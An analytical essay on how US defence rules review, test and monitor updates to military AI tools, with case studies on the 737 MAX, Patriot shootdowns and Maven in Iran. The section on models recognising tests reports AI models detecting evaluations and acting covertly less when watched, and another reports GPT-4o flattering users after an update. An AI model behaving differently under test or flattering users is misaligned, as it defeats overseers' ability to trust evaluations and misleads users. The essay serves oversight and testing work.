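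Workload is the main practical argument for a narrow rule. Suppose each of the 300 AI projects changed its model four times a year, and one change in ten counted as substantial. Senior officials would have 120 cases a year, more than two a week, and would probably approve them with little scrutiny of their own. Extending only the lower-level duties, such as testing and documentation, to decision-support tools would avoid this problem.

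Neither proposal would catch the tenfold rise in the earlier example with 1,000 reports, because an officer still approved every proposal. Catching it would require a trigger based on how the system is used. For example, the programme could carry out a fresh review whenever the share of cases that officers independently check falls by more than an agreed amount.

### The "material change" test for counter-drone weapons

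On 28 September 2026, Hegseth issued a memo to speed up the use of weapons against drones, after a series of drone incursions over US bases. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk".

The directive requires a new senior review for any substantial change, while under the memo, a change justifies repeating the safety review only if it is material and also creates a new risk. A careful reviewer could use the reference to the same configuration to argue that a weapon with a new threshold no longer has the configuration that passed. A service in a hurry could reply that changing one number doesn't create a new configuration.

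The two documents also cover different questions. A weapons safety review is mainly about accidents, such as a weapon firing when it shouldn't, so a tool that takes over more decisions without malfunctioning may not count as a new risk. Many counter-drone weapons also qualify for the directive's exemption for base defence. An update that moves such a weapon's operator from approving each shot to supervising might therefore require neither a senior review nor a repeated safety review.

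The memo also makes refusal harder than approval. An official who denies a request must document the reasons, and Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". If an approval takes more than 30 days, the requester notifies the defense secretary's office. A base without working defences is also in danger, so these rules address a real problem, but they give a hesitant reviewer a reason to call a change immaterial.

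Legal reviews continue, and lawyers generally have 10 days to finish them after getting the information they need. Under a corrected copy of the memo, dated 5 November, completed reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. The earlier version named a deputy general counsel instead and said this deputy would help coordinate a fielding review, a line the corrected copy omits. The edit doesn't show that fielding reviews have ended, and the Pentagon did not immediately explain it.

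### Legal weapons reviews and the British rules

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. Britain and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when a service modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

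Article 36 doesn't specify when a modified weapon becomes a new one. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* extends review to existing weapons whose modification alters their function, and to weapons that have passed a review and later change. Read broadly, this could require legal review of nearly every software release. A narrower approach would reopen the review only when a change could alter the legal conclusion, for instance by making a weapon worse at telling soldiers from civilians. Lawyers could make this workable by stating in the original review which changes it covers.

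Views also differ on whether decision-support tools need review. Klonowska (2022), in *Article 36*, argued that states should review these tools because they can shape how forces attack, even though they don't fire weapons. A state that reviews only weapons in the ordinary sense would not need to review a model swap in Maven.

Even a full legal review might approve an update that transfers decisions to software. In the example with 1,000 reports, a lawyer who considered only accuracy would prefer the new version. But the protocol also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A lawyer applying that requirement would ask what an officer can verify in the 72 seconds the new version leaves for each proposal.

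British policy covers tools as well as weapons. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI across the armed forces and the ministry. It requires teams to assess ethical risks, makes named senior officers responsible for how their organisations use AI, and treats assurance as continuing through a system's life. A British team that replaced the model in a targeting tool should therefore have an existing risk assessment to reopen. But the policy depends on the team recognising that the change matters, which is also the weak point of the American rule.

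### The Boeing 737 MAX

Official inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX describe in detail what can happen when software is given more control and reviewers reopen only some of the earlier assessments. The case involved no AI, and the software changed during development, before any airline had the aircraft.

The software, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only when the angle of the wing to the airflow and the force of the manoeuvre were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect, and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. The new version no longer required the force to be high, so a single faulty angle sensor could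 set it off.

The 2.5-degree figure also understated the software's authority because it applied to each activation. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could activate again.

Boeing tested the new version in flight. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that flight-test staff at the aviation regulator, the FAA, knew about the change. Key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told investigators they did not know about it. Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the FAA. An FAA spokesman had said in 2019 that the change did not trigger another safety assessment because it did not affect high-speed cruise, which the agency considered the most critical phase of flight. In effect, the FAA used the old version's worst case to decide whether the new version needed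 a review.

An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in 2019 that the safety and hazard assessments had not consistently kept up with changes to MCAS, and that possible effects on the crew's workload had not been identified. Information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments, which made its overall effect hard to see.

In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The agency agreed, believing that the software activated only in rare high-speed conditions, as it had in the old design. Nobody reopened that decision before the aircraft entered service. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. That crash and a second one in Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. Indonesian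 investigators found several other contributing causes in the Lion Air crash, including a badly calibrated sensor, so MCAS's increased authority does not by itself explain the crash.

A military programme can apply this by listing the decisions that relied on the old version, such as how long operators train, how many are on shift and what their manual covers. The person responsible for each decision then needs to know what the new version controls. For the invented building tool, the list would include the staffing of 20 reviewer-hours a day, because that was set when the tool made 200 proposals, not 1,000.

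In December 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It also told the agency to schedule checks at several points during certification to see whether changes have made a system novel. Directive 3000.09 similarly involves comparing a modified weapon with the one that senior officials approved, but it sets no dates for doing so once the weapon is in use.

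## Testing the new version against the old one

A change that doesn't go through senior review may still need testing. Directive 3000.09 has separate testing rules, which apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. Decision-support tools such as Maven come under the Pentagon's general rules on testing software.

### Retesting under the weapons directive

Before a weapon enters full use, troops normally try it in realistic conditions during initial operational testing. Section 3 of the Department of Defense directive requires "appropriate" testing of later changes to ensure that critical safety features still work. Testers must also look for new *operating states*. The directive defines a state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system" and uses a *state transition matrix* to show which states can lead to which others, as the table of states in a baseline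 does.

Each new or revised state needs additional tests. If the transitions change, testers may have to repeat operational testing of the whole weapon. For the drone that gains a tank-hunting mode, testers should find a new state (searching) and a new transition into it, and then test how the drone behaves while it searches.

The 2012 version of the directive explicitly required a regression test, which checks that a new version still does what the old one did and has no new unwanted behaviour. The 2023 version dropped that term and requires "best-available DoD means and methods" instead. Testers can now choose methods that suit AI better than a fixed list of expected answers, but an inspector would find it harder to show that a programme had tested too little. If the Pentagon has issued the revision due in September 2026, the wording may have changed again.

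The directive's retesting rules mainly concern safety, but an update could let one operator supervise 40 munitions instead of four while leaving every safety feature intact. Additional tests of new states take place "as directed by" the director of operational test and evaluation, who runs the Pentagon's independent test office, so they depend partly on whether that office has enough staff to review updates.

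### Rules for frequently released software

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.96* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing of software, including tools that are not weapons. It calls for regression tests when developers build a release, when testers examine it, and before it moves to the live network. These tests are meant to protect "previously completed capabilities", so an update that keeps those capabilities but also lets the tool take over some of the officers' work would pass.

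Other parts of the manual come closer to measuring effective authority. Test plans must include realistic missions for each release and cover users' workload and trust in the system. A tester who applied these rules to the invented building tool should notice that reviewers get only 72 seconds for each of its 1,000 daily proposals. But the manual requires operational testers to work alongside the developers only "as resources allow".

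The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) gives developers the job of writing, selecting and running regression tests, and government testers the job of checking that the tests are adequate. The set of tests grows with every release, so developers may run only some of them, chosen based on the risk to the mission. At a minimum, they should test the changed part and the parts that interact with it. A change that affects the whole design needs broader testing. A model swap will often be such a change, because the prompts, the search tools and the display all depend on what the model produces.

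The guidebook also warns that software can depend on another component's errors. Suppose the old model overstated its confidence, so a developer set a high threshold to compensate. A new model with accurate confidence scores would then miss targets that the old one found.

For AI, the guidebook recommends statistical pass marks, such as a minimum share of satisfactory answers. A pass mark alone can hide a change in behaviour, because two models may both get 95% of answers right while one fails on blurred photographs and the other on reports about clinics.

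The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is a separate manual for operational testing of AI. It requires testing to keep pace with changes to the model and to continue after fielding. As issued in December 2024, it does not apply to generative AI, though the Pentagon planned to extend it once test procedures had matured. It therefore suits the vision models that draw boxes in Maven but excludes the language models that replaced Claude, although the general software manual still applies to the system around those language models. The Pentagon developmental-testing office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the methods and tools as still emerging.

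### Where a table of states falls short

The building tool has four states: standby, drafting, sending and fallback. There are 12 possible moves from one state to another, and the code allows only some of them. A tester can try all 12 and confirm, for example, that the tool never goes from drafting to sending without an officer's approval. A fifth state would add eight moves.

A new language model can change how a tool behaves without adding a state. If the new model leaves clinics out of its summaries, or searches 12 databases instead of two, the tool is still in the drafting state and the table of states stays the same. The directive's definition of a state is broad enough to include the numbers inside the model, but a table of those would be useless to a tester because a large model has billions of them and a swap can change them all.

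The table is still useful for the ordinary code around the model. If that code enforces the approval step, testers can check that the step works whatever the model writes. This check is less reassuring when the model has general-purpose tools. A model that can write and run its own scripts might message the drone unit directly, without the tool entering the sending state.

### A paired test

A paired test runs the old and new versions on the same scenarios and compares what they do. Software engineers call this differential testing, and the Department of Defense manual on AI lists it among the methods operational testers can use.

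For the building tool, testers could collect several thousand past reports and add invented ones about rare or dangerous situations. They should withhold some of these reports from the developers so that nobody can tune the new version to pass. The manual requires this for the AI it covers. Both versions then run in a copy of the working system with the same data and permissions, and their requests go to a simulated drone unit. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers may need to repeat each scenario.

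The results in this table are invented and cover 1,000 reports.

| What testers compare | Old version | New version | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | 200 proposals | 260 proposals | Who used to deal with the other 60 reports |
| Requests for approval | One for each proposal | One for each batch of 20 | Whether officers open every item in a batch |
| Tools used | Searches 2 databases | Searches 12 databases | Whether officers can check the ten new sources |
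| Scope kept | Opens 10 files outside its assigned area | Opens 20 | Why it opened them, and whether the code should block this |

Each of these four differences could change how much the officers decide, and an accuracy test would probably miss all of them. The new version isn't necessarily worse, since the extra proposals may be good and searching more databases may prevent mistakes.

If the developers changed both the model and the prompt, testers can separate the effects of the two changes by running the old model with the new prompt and the new model with the old prompt. These tests require a working copy of the old version.

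### How many runs the test needs

Suppose testers want to check that the new version never sends a request without approval. If this happens with probability *p* in each run, the chance that it never happens in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 in 1,000, that chance falls below 5% after 2,995 runs. After about 3,000 runs without an unapproved request, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one occurs, they need about 4,700 runs in total to make the same claim.

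That may not be good enough, because a unit that handles 1,000 reports a day could still see almost one unapproved request a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without an unapproved request. For an act this serious, it makes more sense to block it in the code and test the block.

Comparing two versions takes many runs as well. Suppose the old version opens files outside its area in 1% of runs and the new version in 2%. In 100 runs of each, testers would expect one case and two cases, a difference that could easily be chance. The usual formula for the number of runs per version is:

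*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.01 and *p*₂ is 0.02. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The formula gives about 2,300 runs per version. Testing both versions on the same scenarios can reduce this number. If the new version strays wherever the old one did and also in some other scenarios, about 800 scenarios, each run on both versions, are enough. If the two stray in unrelated scenarios, using the same ones barely reduces the number of runs needed.

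These numbers apply only if the scenarios resemble real work. Testers learn very little about other reports by running one report 3,000 times. If they compare the versions on 20 separate measures, they should expect about one false alarm. They therefore need to repeat the test on any measure that seems to have changed.

These runs have to fit within the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. The new version's 3,000 runs can serve both tests, so with 2,300 runs of the old version the total is 5,300. If each run takes five minutes, one copy of the system needs about 18 days and ten copies need less than two. Human review takes longer than the runs. If someone spends six minutes reading the record of each run, the reading takes 530 hours, which would fill all of the invented unit's reviewing time for more than 26 days.

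A 30-day test is possible if software checks the logs for forbidden actions and new tool calls, and people mainly read the runs where the two versions behave differently. The 30 days leave little time to fix a fault and test again.

### A model update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The company describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become too eager to please. As well as flattering users, it fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

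OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company said that several changes had looked helpful separately but caused the problem together. Testing each change separately would therefore not have been enough to catch it. One of the changes added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this probably weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

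A military tool could fail in a similar way. If a new model tends to agree with an officer's existing suspicions, the officer may rate it highly and reject fewer of its proposals. A programme that judged the update by user ratings and acceptance rates would count this as an improvement. To detect this tendency, testers could give the tool the same evidence twice, with a note from the officer favouring one conclusion the first time and the opposite conclusion the second, and count how often the tool changes its answer.

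ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, many of whom complained in public. A fault in a classified tool would affect far fewer people, and they could not discuss it openly. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a release, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the measurements look good.

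### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead if the model detects it and changes its behavior. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. In random pairs of one test record and one real one, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test record as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. The models were better at telling tests from real use when the records showed an AI agent using tools, as military planning software increasingly does.

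Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were more aware of being tested. The experiments used artificial situations, so the size of the effect in a fielded system is unknown.

By early 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was limiting what outside testers were willing to conclude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, examined early versions of the model. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it thought the results would reveal little without much more work. Newer models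 are more capable and are probably at least as good at recognising tests.

A model's ability to recognise tests affects a paired test most when one version is better at it than the other. That version may stay within its scope during the test and stray more often afterwards, so an upgrade could look safer than it is. Using past reports unchanged makes the test harder to recognise. Testers can also run the new version alongside the old one on live reports, without showing anyone the new version's output. The inputs are then real, but the new version can't take real actions, so this method reveals less about tasks with many steps.

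### The Pentagon's operational test office

The operational test office is the main Pentagon body outside a programme that could insist on testing a new version against the old one. Under *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020), it chooses some of the programmes it oversees, approves their operational test plans in writing before testing begins, and sends its own reports to Congress. The armed services' test agencies carry out most of the tests.

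On 28 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He cited an internal review that had found redundant functions, not required by law, that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small office might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly.

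The order halved the staff who can tell a service that its tests are inadequate. It left the service test agencies and the rules on retesting in place, so the number of tests may not have fallen. The office is allowed 46 people, though the actual number in late 2026 may differ. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, or six or seven for each of those 46 people, and the office also has ships, aircraft and missiles to oversee. It does not oversee all the AI projects, and 46 people could not do so closely.

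The weapons directive still requires the services themselves to test changes and to monitor whether a weapon needs more tests. If the test office doesn't look at an update, the service that owns the weapon decides how much testing is enough.

### Continuous benchmarking

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo by one of its fellows, proposes making testing a permanent service instead of something each programme arranges for itself. The Pentagon would test models against standard tasks before buying them and again after deployment. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would keep the results in a central repository, run attacks designed to make the models fail, and measure how well people and AI perform together. The memo proposes adding $10 million to an existing $10 million testing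 and research budget.

The general idea has support among people who advise the Pentagon's testers. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) also argues that testing should be a process that begins early in a system's life, not a single event. Under the 2026 software instruction, organisations pick their own AI benchmarks, so a programme could choose only measures on which the new version does well. A central repository would make that harder and would preserve results from models no longer available.

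The proposed tests of people working with AI would be the most useful for detecting a change in authority. The memo cites an air-combat programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which test pilots often overrode the software too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Testing the software alone would have overstated how much it controlled in practice.

If 300 projects each changed models four times a year and ran their own tests, $10 million would provide about $8,300 per change, or less than $16 for each of the 530 hours of reading in the earlier example. Sharing one benchmark would spread the cost, but suppliers could then train their models to do well on it. It also can't account for one unit's prompts, permissions and staffing. A shared benchmark could screen out poor models before purchase, but each programme would still need a paired test of its own system.

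According to the memo, there is no consensus on how often to retest a deployed model. Testing every six months could leave a swap undetected for up to six months, so it is better to retest whenever the model, prompt or permissions change. If a supplier runs the model on its own servers, the programme may not know when something has changed. It could rerun the same 100 scenarios every day at little cost. That would quickly reveal a jump in out-of-scope actions from 2% to 20%, though a rise from 1% to 2% could go unnoticed for weeks.

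## Watching how operators use the new version, and going back if needed

A paired test compares two versions of the software, but the officers who will use the new version have worked with the old one for months and know roughly where it goes wrong. Suppose the old building tool often mistook grain stores for ammunition depots. Its users learned to open the imagery for every proposed depot and to approve most other proposals quickly. A new version that recognises grain stores but confuses clinics with barracks may make fewer mistakes in total, but the officers will still be checking the depots and quickly approving most other proposals, which may include clinics mistaken for barracks.

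### A better AI and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect with an online game. Paid workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice would break even. Workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

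Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers whose update introduced no new kinds of error did better than before, but those who faced new kinds of error did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin.

A worker who knew the old Marvin's faults perfectly would accept 80 of every 100 recommendations and earn $3.20. Suppose the new version's 15 mistakes all fall among the 80 recommendations she accepts. If she keeps accepting them, she earns $2.60 on the 65 correct ones and loses $2.40 on the 15 wrong ones, so her total drops from $3.20 to 20 cents.

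The workers found out after every round whether they had been right, and their results recovered as they learned the new faults. An officer may wait months to learn that a building was a clinic, or may never learn it. But the workers could not become experts in the game's task itself, whereas a trained officer can judge imagery without knowing the tool's usual errors.

Later work confirms that updates to language models also bring new errors. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that in the worst cases more than 60% of results got worse after an update, and that this was more common when the new model was only slightly better overall. Results often got worse on summarising tasks, partly because even a small drop in score counted. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open-weight models. On one set of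 programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved. Neither study involved users, and frontier models may be steadier.

Users may not notice a swap. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked people to match historical portraits using facial recognition, and switched between a 2017 model and a 2021 model without telling them. Participants had trouble noticing the changes, though the model in use affected their behaviour and their results. When ten regular users of a real photo-matching site could choose between the two models, they formed conflicting theories about how the models differed.

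Telling officers about an update takes little effort and probably helps. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Other research it cites found that a simple notice of the update helped repair trust after failures. Trust can also fall too far. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people who saw an AI give confidently wrong answers bet less on its later answers, and the team earned less as a result.

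### Experiments on military identification

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

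People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most. The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Background also explained only a small part of the variation in who changed their answers.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the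 estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Both groups also seemed to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 trials with AI advice in total, close to the 516 in the study. If so, a cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept her answer would count as rejecting it.

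Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when the instructions described it as still in testing. A release note that praises a new version's test results may therefore make officers more likely to accept its advice before they have seen it work. That response is sensible if the tests were good.

The experiment tested cadets, not experienced targeting officers, and did not change the AI's version partway through. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more reliable version could therefore make officers worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

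### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries fired on friendly aircraft that the system had classified as incoming missiles, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries' operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that training had taught operators to trust the software.

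That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people have no time to check each target. But in 30 days the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system misread one observation in a million, it would make two mistakes in 2 million observations.

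The Defense Science Board also found faults besides automation. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had worked very poorly, as it had in exercises, and batteries had weak links to the rest of the air defences. The panel still judged the missile defence a substantial success, because the Patriots stopped at least eight of the nine missiles and probably all of them. A spokesman for Raytheon, which builds the Patriot, told SpaceNews that the report had confirmed that the system performed as designed. This is consistent with the panel's criticism, which was partly about the design.

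Operators had also lost some of the skills they needed to step in. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some skills for tracking everything in the air had atrophied. A team from the Army Research Laboratory recommended making operator control more effective and reexamining how much expertise crews need, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

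The software's effective authority can grow without an update as the people who supervise it get out of practice, so a programme needs to repeat its baseline measurements even in years when the software doesn't change. Restoring the operators' role can take more than changing a setting. The Defense Science Board expected it to require new software, displays and training.

### The figure of 1,000 targets in Iran

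In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that US forces had used their most advanced AI yet to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran (carried in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, 2026). Two of the Post's sources made a narrower claim in a passage that Reece (2026) quoted on his blog. They said that Maven with Claude had suggested "hundreds of targets" during planning, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

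By September, Segye Ilbo's *AI 무기 전장 확산 속 국제 규범 ‘난항’…11월 후속 논의*, a South Korean report, had turned the Post's figure into a stronger claim, that US forces had *identified* about 1,000 targets with Anthropic's chatbot. The March passages don't establish that, because they are also consistent with hundreds of targets coming from Maven and hundreds more from ordinary staff work.

The official response was limited. On 5 March, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, spoke only about AI in general. His planners had found that AI could help them do hours or days of work in seconds, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Pentagon policy still required humans to select every target. None of this confirms or refutes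 the figure of 1,000. Defense One also described Claude as an add-on that coordinated Maven's other parts and did not directly recommend targets.

You can't tell from the rate of strikes how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because staffs prepare many targets before a war and reviewers work in parallel. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. But if 50 officers had spent ten eight-hour days on the list beforehand, each of those thousand targets would have had four hours of attention, compared with less than five minutes if ten officers had gone through it in a single eight-hour shift.

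To judge the human review, an outsider would need to know how many suggestions the officers rejected, how long they worked, and how many targets they checked against evidence that Maven hadn't selected. None of this appears to be public. A staffing figure from before 2026 helps a little. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison would be more useful with a count of how many of those 2,000 checked targets and how many moved data between systems.

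A strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed 175 people, shows a different weakness. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once been part of the neighboring military base but was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concluded that targeting had moved faster than people could verify it. That is plausible, but its account doesn't establish that Maven proposed the school or how long anyone spent reviewing it. A reviewer with plenty of time could have made the same mistake by relying on the outdated record.

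### Measures after release

A programme can collect much better evidence about its own system. Most tools can log how often officers override proposals, how long they take to approve them, how much they edit them, and how often they ask for more information. A fall in any of these measures after an update has at least two possible explanations.

| Measure that falls | If the tool has improved | If officers are checking less |
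|---|---|---|
| Overrides | It makes fewer mistakes | They miss more of its mistakes |
| Time per approval | The evidence is easier to find | They no longer open the imagery |
| Edits | The drafts need less correction | They send drafts they have only skimmed |
| Requests for more information | It gathers more material beforehand | The summary sounds complete, or answers come too late to be useful |

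Increases are ambiguous too. More overrides may mean the new model is worse, or that officers are still correcting for the old model's faults. A long approval time may mean an officer read carefully or left the screen open during a phone call. If commanders set targets for these figures, officers may click differently to meet them without changing how they check.

Two more measurements help distinguish between the explanations. *Seeded errors* are wrong proposals that testers place among the real ones. *Blind second reviews* repeat the baseline's blind sample after release, with the first officer's decision hidden as well as the tool's proposal.

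| | Better model, same checking | Same model quality, weaker checking |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Fall | Fall |
| Seeded errors that officers catch | About the same share | A smaller share |
| Disagreement between blind reviews and the tool | Falls | About the same |

Both changes can happen together, as in the invented example of 1,000 reports, where rejections fell from 3% to 0.4% of proposals. If officers had kept checking as before, the better model alone would have reduced rejections only to 1.2%.

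Suppose testers seed 50 errors over ten days with each version. If officers catch 30 with the old version and 10 with the new one, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. A smaller change takes much longer to confirm. Detecting a drop from 60% to 50% takes about 385 seeded errors per version, based on the formula for comparing two proportions, or 77 days at five a day.

Seeded errors have to look like the new version's work, because officers may easily spot a mistake written in the old model's style. Testers also need to plant omissions by removing a proposal that the tool should have made. The West Point experiment could not measure whether people notice omissions. Officers should know that the programme seeds errors, but not which cases contain them. Knowing this will probably make them more careful than usual.

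An officer could approve a seeded error and somebody could act on it, so the code that sends requests must block every seeded case, whatever the officer decides. For proposals to use force, seeding errors may be too risky even with this block, and an exercise with realistic workloads is safer.

Blind reviews avoid this danger but take more time. At six minutes each, 100 cases take ten hours, half of the invented unit's daily reviewing time. Blind reviews can also be falsely reassuring if both officers use the same faulty source. Two people who consulted the outdated record of the Minab school would have agreed, so some reviews need fresh imagery or another independent source.

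A change that follows an update may have another cause. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces over-reliance to organisations as well as to users and technical design. A unit may, for example, have lengthened its shifts in the same week as the update. A staged release lets the programme compare units on the new version with those still on the old one. Bansal and colleagues saw a disruption soon after the update that later faded, so measuring only in the first week could exaggerate that problem. It could also miss complacency, which may take months to develop.

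### Preparing to go back

*Rollback* means returning to the earlier version. To roll back a model swap, the programme has to keep the old model together with its prompts, thresholds, permissions and display, because the old model with the new prompts is a third version that nobody has tested. If the supplier hosts the model, the contract needs to guarantee that the old version stays available for a stated period.

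The programme should choose the trigger for a rollback before release, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. Suppose officers caught 60% of seeded errors with the old version. The programme could decide to roll back if they catch fewer than 25 of the first 50 with the new one. If the true catch rate is still 60%, this rule has about a 6% chance of causing an unnecessary rollback. If the rate has fallen to 40%, the rule has about a 90% chance of triggering one. Some events could justify a rollback after happening only once, such as a request sent without approval.

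Someone on duty also needs the authority to order a rollback without waiting for a meeting. A rollback stops new proposals from the faulty version but doesn't cancel the ones officers have already approved, so the programme needs a list of those and people to review them.

A programme may be able to send only some cases back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested a method that estimates which cases the new model is likely to get wrong where the old one was right, and sends those to the old model. It is a proof of concept, and the best warning sign differed between tasks and between updates. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which suppliers of closed models usually don't provide.

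Rollback gets harder with time because people come to depend on the new version. Claude's removal from Maven shows this problem, although it was a replacement rather than a rollback. Two of the Post's sources said most US military units had come to use Maven with Claude daily over the previous year, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*. Responsible Statecraft cited the Post's sources as saying forces would keep using Claude in the war until the Pentagon found a replacement.

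Officers also adapt to the new version, so a late rollback can disrupt their work much as the original update did. Those who have learned the new version's faults must relearn the old one's, and newer staff may never have used the old version. If the unit cut its reviewers or stopped practising manual work because the new tool was faster, it may no longer be able to return to the old way of working.

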